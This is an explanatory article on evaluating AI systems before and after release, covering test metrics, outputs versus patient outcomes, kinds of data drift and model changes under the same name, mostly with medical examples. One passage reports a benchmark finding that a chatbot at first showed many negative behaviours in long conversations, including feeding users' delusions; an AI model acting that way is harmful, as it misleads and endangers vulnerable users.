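# Evaluating AI systems over time as data and context change

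## How AI systems are evaluated, before and after release

Evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) system means measuring how well it does the work people want from it. Developers do most of this before release. They run the system on examples whose right answers they already know, count the mistakes, and judge whether the result is good enough. People rely on a one-time evaluation when they assume that the result of a single test will continue to hold. This is risky because the test reflects the data, users and working conditions at the time, and any of these can change. Many of the clearest cases come from medicine, because hospitals and clinics record what a system advised, what the staff then did and how the patient fared.

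### Models, systems and tests

A model is a mathematical procedure, fitted to past data, that turns an input into an output. For example, one model may take a patient's temperature and blood counts and return a probability of infection, while a large language model takes text and returns text. A system is the model plus the software around it, its input data, the people who use it and the rules they follow.

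AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' work in Penda Health's Nairobi clinics, shows the difference between a model and the system around it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. The rest of the system included a written prompt with Kenyan clinical guidance, a link to the electronic medical record that called the model whenever a clinician moved on from an important field, and a traffic-light display. Clinicians could ignore a yellow alert but had to acknowledge a red one before going on. Penda could replace the model without changing the rest of the system. The rest of the system mattered too. An earlier version that gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button reached only about 60% of visits.

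A system built from accurate models can still perform poorly. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes PeopleLens, smart glasses that tell a blind child who is nearby. One of its models located people in an image, and Microsoft rated it among the best of its kind. The other recognised faces, with more than 90% accuracy in earlier tests. When the combined system was run on realistic footage, in which people did not always face the camera, it recognised 10% of them. Some of that drop surely comes from the harder footage and some perhaps from combining the models, but a developer who had only the two separate scores would have expected a much better result.

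Both kinds of test require a test set, a collection of examples that the developers kept out of training. Each example has a label, the correct answer that evaluators compare with the system's output. Some labels are available from the start, but others never arrive or arrive late, as when an infection appears three days after the prediction. A metric is a rule for summarizing how the outputs compare with the labels as a number, such as the percentage of right answers. That number means little without a baseline, which is the level of performance or way of working that evaluators compare the system with. For a hospital, the obvious baseline is how well its staff do without the system.

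### A worked example

A hypothetical hospital treats 10,000 patients a year, of whom 1,000 develop a dangerous infection. A model estimates each patient's risk from routine measurements, and an alarm sounds when the estimate reaches the decision threshold, a level the hospital has chosen. By the end of the year, the staff know which patients developed the infection and can tally the results.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
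|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| No infection | 900 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,700 | 8,300 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the proportion of infected patients for whom the alarm sounded, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Specificity is the proportion of uninfected patients for whom it did not sound, here 8,100 of 9,000, or 90%. Both measures group patients by outcome, but as Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, nobody knows the outcome at the time of the prediction. A nurse who hears an alarm needs to know the share of alarms that are right, which medical writers call the positive predictive value and computer scientists call precision. Here it is 800 of 1,700, or 47%.

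So more than half the alarms are false, even though the score correctly raises no alarm for nine in ten of the patients without an infection. Those patients outnumber the infected nine to one, so wrongly flagging a tenth of them still produces many false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct therefore depends on how common the infection is, and with the same score it would be lower in a hospital where infections were rarer.

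Overall accuracy, the most familiar metric, is the proportion of all patients whom the score classifies correctly. Here it is 8,900 of 10,000, or 89%. A system that never raised an alarm would score higher, at 90%, because it would be right about the 9,000 uninfected patients. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, warns that accuracy can mislead in this way when a condition is rare.

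Van Calster and colleagues recommend net benefit, a metric that accounts for the harm each kind of mistake does. It is the proportion of patients with a true alarm, minus the proportion with a false alarm multiplied by t/(1 − t), where t is the decision threshold. Suppose the hospital sounds the alarm at a risk of 10%. It is then accepting up to nine needless checks for every infection caught, so a false alarm counts for one ninth of a true one. The net benefit is 0.08 − 0.09 × 1/9 = 0.07, equivalent to catching 700 infections per 10,000 patients with no false alarms. Sounding the alarm for everybody would give 0.10 − 0.90 × 1/9 = 0, and sounding it for nobody also gives 0, so by this measure the score is well worth using. But if the staff thought a false alarm was as harmful as a true one was useful, the net benefit would be 0.08 − 0.09 = −0.01, and the hospital would do better to switch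 the alarm off. Testing the model on more data cannot determine which weighting is right. Van Calster and colleagues insist that the threshold should be chosen on medical grounds, and that good statistical scores alone cannot justify using a model.

The Epic Sepsis Model, widely used in US hospitals, predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a later check by outside researchers on 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model had an AUROC of 0.63 and, at a working threshold, identified 33% of sepsis cases.

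### Outputs, decisions and outcomes

All the numbers so far concern outputs. A hospital buys a risk score to make better decisions, such as giving the right patients antibiotics earlier. It wants those decisions to improve outcomes, meaning what happens in the world after people use the system. In this example, the outcome is whether patients recover.

Better outputs from an AI system may fail to improve decisions, or may improve decisions without improving outcomes. Suppose the developers of the invented score raise its sensitivity, but the night staff have learned to dismiss its alarms. Patients are then treated no sooner, even though the outputs are better. If the staff do respond, and give antibiotics two hours earlier to every patient who needs them, the same number of patients may still die because the local strain resists the drug.

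In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave ten medical scenarios to three language models from 2024 and to 1,298 members of the British public. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than a control group who used their usual sources at home, mostly internet searches. People with the models and people in the control group did about equally well at choosing what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

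In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out part of what the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but people often failed to include it in their final answer. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict these problems. Newer models may well be better at drawing information out of people, but only another test with people would show whether they are.

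Decisions can also be better than the AI outputs that inform them. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care physicians to treat complex cases on paper, and counted how often they picked a treatment that a panel of five experts had rated best. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation did so 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for unaided physicians, a difference that was not statistically significant. Always following the recommendation would have given a rate of 31.8%. When the advice was weak, physicians often chose a similar treatment instead, for instance by accepting the advice on fluids but changing the number of blood-pressure drugs. The researchers think this was probably because advice that conflicted with a physician's own view prompted a second look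 at the case. The accuracy of the advice was therefore a poor guide to the quality of the decisions, though the experiment could not show how patients would have fared.

That requires a trial with patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran one on AI Consult in 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool, and the trial included 9,691 patients. Unusually, it measured all three levels.

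- At the level of outputs, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate.
- At the level of decisions, reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis appropriate when the clinician had the tool (the odds were 1.74 times as high), and the same went for the treatment plan (1.71 times).
- At the level of outcomes, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it.

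After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the last comparison favoured the tool, but not significantly. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. Part of the explanation is that most people who visit a primary-care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The article adds that detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions might take more than 100,000 patients. A second reason may be that the tool improved the notes more than the care, since it comments on the record as the clinician types and the reviewers judged decisions from that record.

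Few studies measure outcomes. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, covers 11 studies, of which eight reported effects on clinicians and five reported effects on patients. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) reviewed 11,628 publications on language models in medicine and found that 2.5% used a randomised, controlled or prospective design. Only 84 were randomised trials. Among the trials that named their model, the typical one tested a model released 21 months earlier, and half did not specify the version.

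### What testing before release does well

The main advantage of testing before release is control. If two models are tested on the same examples with the same metric, any difference in their scores comes from the models, and other people can repeat the comparison. In *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in “the Wild”*, Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025) say that standard benchmarks (shared tests, each with its own metric) allow this kind of fair comparison, but warn that developers can tune a model to a benchmark and gain little elsewhere. Tests before release are also quick, and a model's mistakes during them harm no one.

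Testing on past records can also give early warning, if evaluators look at subgroups as well as the average. Before their experiment with physicians, Sivaraman and colleagues tested the sepsis model on the records of 6,928 past patients. They could not observe how these patients would have fared under different treatment, so they gave extra weight to cases where the doctor had happened to do what the model would have advised, and looked at the outcomes. Overall, the model's advice did better than the doctors' own choices. But doctors most want help with patients for whom the plausible treatments differ widely, and in that group the advantage disappeared, a statistically significant drop.

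Testing the whole system reveals faults that testing the model alone cannot. At Penda, acknowledging a red alert triggered another call to the model, which could produce another red alert on a note the clinician had not finished writing. Korom and colleagues report that testing exposed this loop and the engineers removed it. The tool also raised too many red alerts over gaps in the patient's history, so Penda made the threshold for those alerts more lenient.

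A good result may not carry over to other places or years. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish internal validation, on data from the same population that the developers used, from external validation, on patients from another place, period or setting. Their example is ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and was developed with patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. Among 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, the model still ranked patients very well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied, a problem that checking only the ranking would have missed.

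### Monitoring after release

Even a demanding external validation covers data only up to a certain date. After that, the mix of patients may change (covariate shift), the infection may become more or less common (label shift), or the signs that used to precede it may stop predicting it (concept drift). These changes can be detected only by taking measurements while the system is in use.

The usual name for such measurement is post-deployment monitoring. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted a definition in March 2026, which *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sets out in two parts. "Post-deployment" is the period after a system goes into at least partial working operation. "Monitoring" is any type of measurement, whether continuous or not. The definition is deliberately broad. It covers a trial run on a single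 ward if the staff act on the alarms, and it counts both a yearly audit and a live dashboard as monitoring. The paper limits the definition to the system and whatever interacts with it directly, which excludes, for example, the effect of AI on the economy.

In the invented hospital, the number of alarms, about five a day, is the easiest thing to monitor, since staff can count them without knowing whether any was right. The share of alarms that were right, 47%, takes longer to measure because someone has to find out which of the patients with alarms had the infection. Sensitivity is the hardest to track because it depends on finding the 200 infected patients who never triggered an alarm.

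## The kinds of change that can follow release

Let x stand for the inputs a model receives, such as a patient's temperature and blood counts, and y for the true answer, here whether the patient develops the infection. The joint distribution P(x, y) is how often each combination of inputs and answer occurs. Data drift is any change in P(x, y) over time.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

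The joint distribution splits into two factors in either of two ways:

- P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x)
- P(x, y) = P(x|y) P(y)

Here P(x) is how common each set of measurements is among the patients, and P(y|x) is the chance of infection for a patient with given measurements. P(y) is how common the infection is, and P(x|y) is how common each set of measurements is among infected patients and, separately, among uninfected patients.

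In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose the invented hospital opens a ward for elderly people. Its patients are now older on average, but a patient of a given age with given blood counts is as likely to develop the infection as before. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, point out that a model that has learned P(y|x) correctly stays valid after such a change. Real models can still do worse. A model may be too simple to fit every kind of patient, so it makes more errors when the patients it fits badly become more common. The new patients may also include kinds that were absent from its training data, and its estimates for them are not guaranteed to be accurate.

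In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. Suppose better hygiene makes the infection half as common, so that 500 of the 10,000 patients develop it, and these patients look just like the infected patients of earlier years. The score still separates the two groups as well as before, and sensitivity and specificity stay at 80% and 90%. The alarm sounds for 400 patients with the infection and for 950 of the 9,500 without it, so 30% of the 1,350 alarms are right, down from 47%. The risk estimates have also become too high. If patients with an estimated risk of 10% used to develop the infection 10% of the time, they now do so 5% of the time, and the hospital's threshold no longer matches the risk it chose.

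In concept drift, P(y|x) changes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds the condition that P(x) stays the same, which isolates the change in P(y|x). Suppose a new strain infects fewer frail patients than the old one did and more patients recovering from routine surgery. The score uses measurements taken before the infection develops, so the distribution of its inputs stays the same, and the unchanged model still raises 1,700 alarms. If 1,000 patients fall ill as before but the alarms catch only 700 of them, sensitivity has fallen to 70% and 1,000 of the alarms are false.

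| | At release | Label shift | Concept drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the infection | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Alarms | 1,700 | 1,350 | 1,700 |
| Correct alarms | 800 | 400 | 700 |
| False alarms | 900 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Missed infections | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 47% | 30% | 41% |
| Overall accuracy | 89% | 89.5% | 87% |

A hospital that counted only its alarms would notice the label shift but overlook the concept drift, which is more dangerous because the score misses 100 more infections.

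The definitions overlap. When the infection becomes rarer, the chance of infection falls for patients with any given measurements, so P(y|x) has changed and label shift also fits the looser definition of concept drift. The distinction is still useful because the new infection rate is enough to correct every risk estimate after a label shift, whereas when the new strain arrives, nobody knows the new relation between measurements and infection until the hospital has seen who falls ill.

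Papers also use different names for these changes, so a formula identifies a change more reliably than its name does. The survey *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists seven terms for a change in P(y|x), including "population drift" and "conditional shift". *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) uses "concept drift" for any change in the distribution of the data, "real drift" for a change in P(y|x) and "virtual drift" for a change in P(x).

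### Abrupt, gradual and recurring change

Any of these shifts can be fast or slow. In abrupt drift, the distribution changes at a single moment, as when a hospital switches to a new laboratory analyser overnight. In gradual drift, as Hinder and colleagues define it, the old and new distributions coexist for a time. For example, while a new strain displaces an old one, each patient catches one or the other, and the new one becomes steadily more likely. Hinder and colleagues use "incremental drift" for a distribution that moves smoothly, as when a town's population ages, though many people would call that gradual too. In recurring drift, an earlier distribution comes back, often with the seasons.

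A sudden drop in sensitivity and a gradual decline can produce the same annual figure. Suppose infections occur at a steady rate and sensitivity drops from 80% to 70% overnight at the end of June. The figure for the year is 75%, the same as if sensitivity had declined steadily from 80% in January to 70% in December. The staff should look for an event that summer only if the drop was sudden.

### Corrupted data, updates and new uses

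Corrupted data are records that a fault has altered on their way to the model. Suppose the hospital's laboratory feed breaks and the software fills in a normal white-cell count for everyone. The patients have not changed, but their scores fall and fewer alarms sound. If the developers retrained the model on these records, it would learn to ignore white-cell counts, and would still ignore them after engineers repaired the feed. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) separates corruption from drift for this reason. The observed P(x) changes, but the relation that the model should learn does not, so adapting to the new data is a mistake.

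Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, express the distinction formally, writing x for the true features and x\* for the recorded ones. A change in the population alters P(x, y), while a fault in the data pipeline alters P(x\*|x). Their example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If subscribers listen less, more of them will leave. If the software fails to match subscribers with their listening records and enters zeros, recorded listening also falls, but subscribers are no more likely to leave.

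The researchers simulated both events and estimated the model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity in a number from 0 to 1. They used a standard method that assumes the population has changed. When listening really fell, the estimate was off by 0.01 on average. When the records failed to match, it was off by 0.16, more than the 0.09 error from assuming that performance had not changed.

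Dolin and colleagues list missing test results and faulty data entry under covariate shift. That fits poorly, because covariate shift requires P(y|x) to stay the same, and it changes in the recorded data. Once the fault has entered zeros for active subscribers, a smaller share of subscribers with zero recorded listening leave than before, which looks like concept drift to anyone who sees only the records.

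The system itself can change, for example through a vendor's update, without any data drift. Suppose the supplier of the risk score releases a version that gives slightly higher estimates. More patients cross the 10% threshold, alarms increase, and the staff may look for an outbreak that does not exist. The 80% sensitivity was measured on the old version, so somebody has to measure it again on the new one. The same would be true if Penda Health replaced GPT-4o with another model.

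Context shift is a change in who uses a system, for what purpose, or within what workflow. *Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health* covers part of this when it lists new settings, new clinical knowledge and new user requirements among the changes that can follow release. Suppose doctors in the invented hospital begin to treat the absence of an alarm as sufficient reason to send a patient home. Of the 8,300 patients without an alarm, 200 (2.4%) have the infection. The hospital may accept that rate while nurses are watching those patients on the ward, but not once they are at home. Even if the model, the patients and every metric were unchanged since release, the doctors would be relying on a test of a different use.

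### Drift and degradation

Degradation is a fall in measured performance or outcomes large enough to matter for the use at hand. Dolin and colleagues write it as M₀ − M₁ > τ, where M₀ and M₁ are performance before and after release and τ is the largest drop users will accept. Stanford HAI's *What is Model Drift?* defines "model drift" as a decline in performance caused by changes in data, which combines cause and effect in one term. Keeping them separate is better because data can drift without harming performance, and performance can fall while the inputs look the same.

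Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, found data drift without a measured drop in performance. They studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after the start of COVID-19 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A statistical test on the images and the model's outputs detected the first wave, though with a delay. The model's AUROC, averaged over the 14 conditions it looked for, stayed stable, but an average can hide a problem with one condition. When they artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the overall scores moved by less than 3%, while the scores for individual conditions were more sensitive.

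In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which the model's performance could not degrade. They altered the internal numbers that an X-ray model computes from an image, but only in ways that do not affect its final layer, so the outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. A monitor that tracked the internal numbers still raised an alarm in all six trials, while one that tracked the outputs raised none.

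The new strain in the invented hospital is the opposite case. The inputs and the number of alarms stay the same, but the score misses more infections. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports the same pattern in an experiment where only P(y|x) changed. None of the indicators that work without labels moved in any time window in either domain tested.

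Whether a change counts as degradation can also depend on the metric. When the infection became half as common, overall accuracy rose from 89% to 89.5% and missed infections fell from 200 to 100, but the share of alarms that were correct fell from 47% to 30%. If the main danger is that nurses stop answering alarms, the share of correct alarms matters most.

### Hard cases

Replacing a scanner changes the images an AI system receives. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's system on past mammograms from British screening services. It flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older model by the same manufacturer, though some of that gap may come from differences between the women. The team then ran the system in the background at 12 London sites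 in 2023, with a threshold based on data from 2016. At the two screening services involved, it flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human reader flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The system could still rank the women by risk, with an AUROC of 0.98 as in the earlier data, but the threshold was wrong for the new data, and the team reset it after about two weeks.

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) classes a new scanner as covariate shift because the images change. Castro and colleagues use a separate term, acquisition shift, for a change in how the image records the anatomy. Their term is more exact, because covariate shift requires the same pattern of pixels to mean the same thing on both machines, and nothing ensures that it does. With a new scanner, as with a broken feed, the measurement has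 changed and the patients have not. But the new images are accurate and will keep coming, so in this case it is right to adapt the system to them.

A revised guideline can change the labels while the patients stay the same. US hospitals report urinary infections linked to catheters under an official definition, which changed in 2009 to exclude cases without symptoms and in 2015 to exclude those with low bacterial counts. According to *Catheter-associated urinary tract infections (CAUTIs) and non-CAUTI hospital-onset urinary tract infections*, these changes appear to be the main reason that reported rates fell, while the rate of positive urine cultures seemed unaffected. This fits the formula for concept drift, since the same measurements now lead to a different label. Castro and colleagues call it annotation shift.

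Suppose a new definition removes the 200 mildest of the invented hospital's 1,000 infections, and the score had caught half of those. The score now catches 700 of the remaining 800, so sensitivity rises from 80% to 87.5%, while the share of alarms that are correct falls from 47% to 41%. Neither change reflects a difference in the patients' health. A guideline that changes treatment, by contrast, can change who recovers.

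The kind of shift depends on what the model predicts. A flu season is label shift for a model that detects flu, and Dolin and colleagues classify it that way. The invented score predicts another infection, and a flu season brings many feverish patients who do not have that infection. The measurements typical of uninfected patients change, so P(x|y) changes and specificity probably falls.

*Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves "concept drift" for unforeseeable changes and treats hot summers and cold winters as part of the concept. This makes sense if developers trained and tested the model over several winters. If they tested it only from April to September, the first winter is a real change in its data, even though the season was predictable.

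The formulas help least when people use a language model for something nobody tested. Suppose a hospital tests a model on summarising discharge letters, and the staff begin to ask it about drug doses. The inputs have changed, but the original test never defined correct answers to questions about doses, so there is no earlier P(y|x) or score to compare with. This is a context shift, and the hospital needs a first evaluation of the new use because the score for summaries is weak evidence of how well the model answers questions about doses.

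### Why the kinds are hard to separate

One event often causes several shifts. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) studied the records of more than 40,000 patients at one US hospital from 2008 to 2019 and trained models to predict which patients would die there. During that period, the hospital switched from ICD-9 diagnosis codes to their successor, ICD-10. Although the researchers grouped both sets of codes into common categories, they still found covariate shift, concept drift and worse model performance around the switch.

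The same event can also count as a different kind of shift depending on what the hospital records. Suppose that among patients with a fever, frail patients have a 30% chance of the infection and others have a 10% chance. If half of the feverish patients are frail, a feverish patient has a 20% chance of infection on average. If the frail share rises to 80%, that chance rises to 26%, although the risk within each group is unchanged. This is covariate shift for a model that receives frailty as an input and concept drift for one that does not. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, give a similar example, in which a change in how ill patients are alters the apparent link between a treatment and recovery, although the treatment works as well as before. They argue that drifts with different causes can look alike in P(x, y) and still need different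 responses.

The problem is harder without labels. Suppose alarms at the invented hospital fall from 1,700 to 1,350 a year. The infection may have become half as common, in which case the score misses 100 infections. But a broken feed that lowers the scores could also leave 1,350 alarms, say 600 correct and 750 false, with the infection just as common as before. The score would then miss 400 infections. The number of alarms is the same in both cases, but checking the inputs might distinguish them, since a broken feed often leaves traces such as identical blood counts. Roschewitz and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in medical images, where a change in image characteristics can shift a model's outputs much as a change in prevalence would. Their method compares the images as well as the outputs and can often tell the two changes apart, but it has no category for concept drift.

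*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves that no detector that combines scores computed from the inputs can beat chance at detecting pure concept drift, in which only P(y|x) changes. Concept drift often comes with a change in the inputs, which engineers use as a warning. However, *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (2024) cautions that the presence and severity of input changes do not always correlate with those of concept drift. In a model that predicts illness, for example, a large change in the inputs may be harmless, while a serious change in who falls ill may come with only a small one.

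## The argument that one evaluation is not enough

The case for testing a system again after release has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A test result is an estimate of how well the system works under the conditions of the test.
2. Those conditions change.
3. Some of the changes make performance or outcomes worse by enough to matter.
4. The people who use the system do not reliably notice this unaided.
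5. Somebody therefore has to renew the result.

Hardly anyone denies that conditions change, but people disagree about how often the change does harm, who would notice it, and whether another test is the best use of the money.

### A test result is an estimate for the conditions tested

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model on hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an AUROC well below the figures reported by its maker, Epic. The two groups had measured different things, so the gap does not show that the model had decayed. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted every case billed as sepsis and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician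 intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the US government's and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong on its own terms. But a score that rises once a doctor has ordered antibiotics can identify sepsis accurately and still come too late to be a useful warning. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis at Michigan, the model identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics promptly.

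The model's performance depended on where it was used as well as on the definition. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside tests of the model. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

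*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes a second version of the model, which Epic released in November 2022 and which hospitals tune on their own records. More than three years later, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) published a test at several health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 hospital visits at four of them while the old version ran silently in the background. The new version was clearly better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, but its performance varied between health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to sound the alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and Emory Healthcare at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%. The share of patients with an alert who went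 on to develop sepsis ranged from 13% to 26%.

A test result can depend on conditions that the people running the test don't see. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that looks for hip fractures in X-rays. It had an AUROC of 0.78 on images it was not trained on. Researchers then compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, weight and pain, and whose X-rays came from the same kinds of scanner with the same priority. The AUROC fell to 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Much of the model's apparent performance had come from the way the hospitals handled their patients, which a hospital can change without considering the effect on the model.

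Testing a model in many places before release shows how much its performance varies, but each hospital still has to check how well the model works on its own patients. In an example from the same paper, researchers tested a model that predicts deaths among COVID-19 patients on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, with an expected range of 0.63 to 0.87 at a new site. The number of deaths was on average 65% of the number predicted, with an expected range of 23% to 189% at a new site. So the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur at one hospital and about half as many as occur at another. A test at a single hospital would not have revealed this range.

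### The conditions change

A hospital's patients, equipment and practices change over the years. With a hosted language model, the system itself can change too. The provider runs the model on its own computers, customers request it by name, and the provider can alter or replace the model without changing the name.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave an early demonstration in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, which put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about chance level, while the older GPT-3.5 improved. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so some of any difference between two dates is noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that the 2023 study measured this noise. When the researchers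 repeated their questions, the same version's answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another, far too little to explain a fall of 33 percentage points.

A more recent comparison used SpiralBench, which scores how chatbots behave in long conversations, including whether they feed a user's delusions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the benchmark's original results, from just after the launch of ChatGPT-5 in mid-August 2025, with a second team's run in early October. ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones in August. In October, under the same name, it showed roughly ten times as many positive behaviours as negative ones. ChatGPT-4o, which served as a control, scored roughly the same both times, so differences in how the two teams ran the test are unlikely to explain the change.

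*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) followed several models for 13 months. Each model read a start-up's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Within each study, only the founder's name and university varied, so any difference in the money was a response to those details. The first round, in September 2025, tested four models. A year later, the providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the route Facchini used to reach it. The fourth was still available under its old name, but the extra money it gave to graduates of elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. The successors of the other models favoured the same graduates by different amounts.

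The models therefore favoured elite graduates in every run, but the size of the bias changed. An investor who only wanted to know whether the models had this bias could have relied on the earlier result for the whole period. One who used the 2025 figures to correct for it would have been wrong by 2026. How long a result stays valid depends partly on how precise a claim people use it to support.

An organisation that runs a model on its own computers can stop the model from changing, but its patients can still change. Customers of a hosted model have to rely on the provider's assurance that the model stays the same. Anthropic states in its documentation that it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a large change in a Claude model under the same name. When low-effort reasoning was requested,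 the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and in none in August. The model itself may well have been identical, and the software that serves it may have changed instead, but a customer's old test results would be out of date either way.

Some reports of this kind deserve less trust than others. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment with GPT-4o as an evaluator. The effect was strong in all eight runs in May and exactly zero in all eight runs in June, although the protocol and the dated version of the model were the same. The researchers infer that the model was updated without notice. They may be right, but a fault in their own software could also produce an exact zero every time.

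### Some of the changes do harm

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, made an early attempt to measure how models age. They took four standard kinds of model and 32 datasets, which covered the weather in Basel, waiting times at outpatient clinics, flight delays at US airports and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations they ran 20,000 simulations. Each time, they picked a date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from dT days later. They then calculated

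E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the mean squared error and t₀ is the date of training. A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled. They reported degradation in 91% of the combinations, although they had chosen datasets without abrupt changes.

That figure should be read with caution because they did not state how large a rise in error counted as degradation, so some of the 91% may be rises too small to matter to any user. The patterns are more informative than the total. Some errors rose gradually, while others rose sharply after a long period of good performance. In a third group, the typical error stayed moderate but the spread around it widened, making individual predictions less and less reliable. On the same weather data, a neural network began to fail after a year while a linear model stayed accurate.

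Vela and colleagues' results show that the amount of drift in the data is a poor guide to the damage, since the same change can do little harm to one model and ruin another. A random forest, for example, predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data, so it can never predict a share price above the highest one it has seen, however smoothly the price rises. Vela and colleagues also conclude that ageing is a phenomenon of its own, which drift can trigger but not fully explain. This goes too far, because a trained model is a fixed formula, and if new data came from the same distribution as before, its expected error would be the same on any date.

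A later test had a similar result. *Dyport*, a benchmark for models that generate biomedical hypotheses, fixed the training date at 2015 and tested the models on the years from 2016 to 2022. Every model's performance declined gradually over that period.

In medicine, a model's predicted probabilities usually become less accurate over time, while its ranking of patients by risk stays about as good. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the predicted rate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The predictions rose because patients had become older and sicker, but surgery and care had improved. The AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.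 Similarly, models of kidney injury built on 2003 data from US veterans' hospitals ranked patients about as well in 2012 as at the start but increasingly overestimated their risk.

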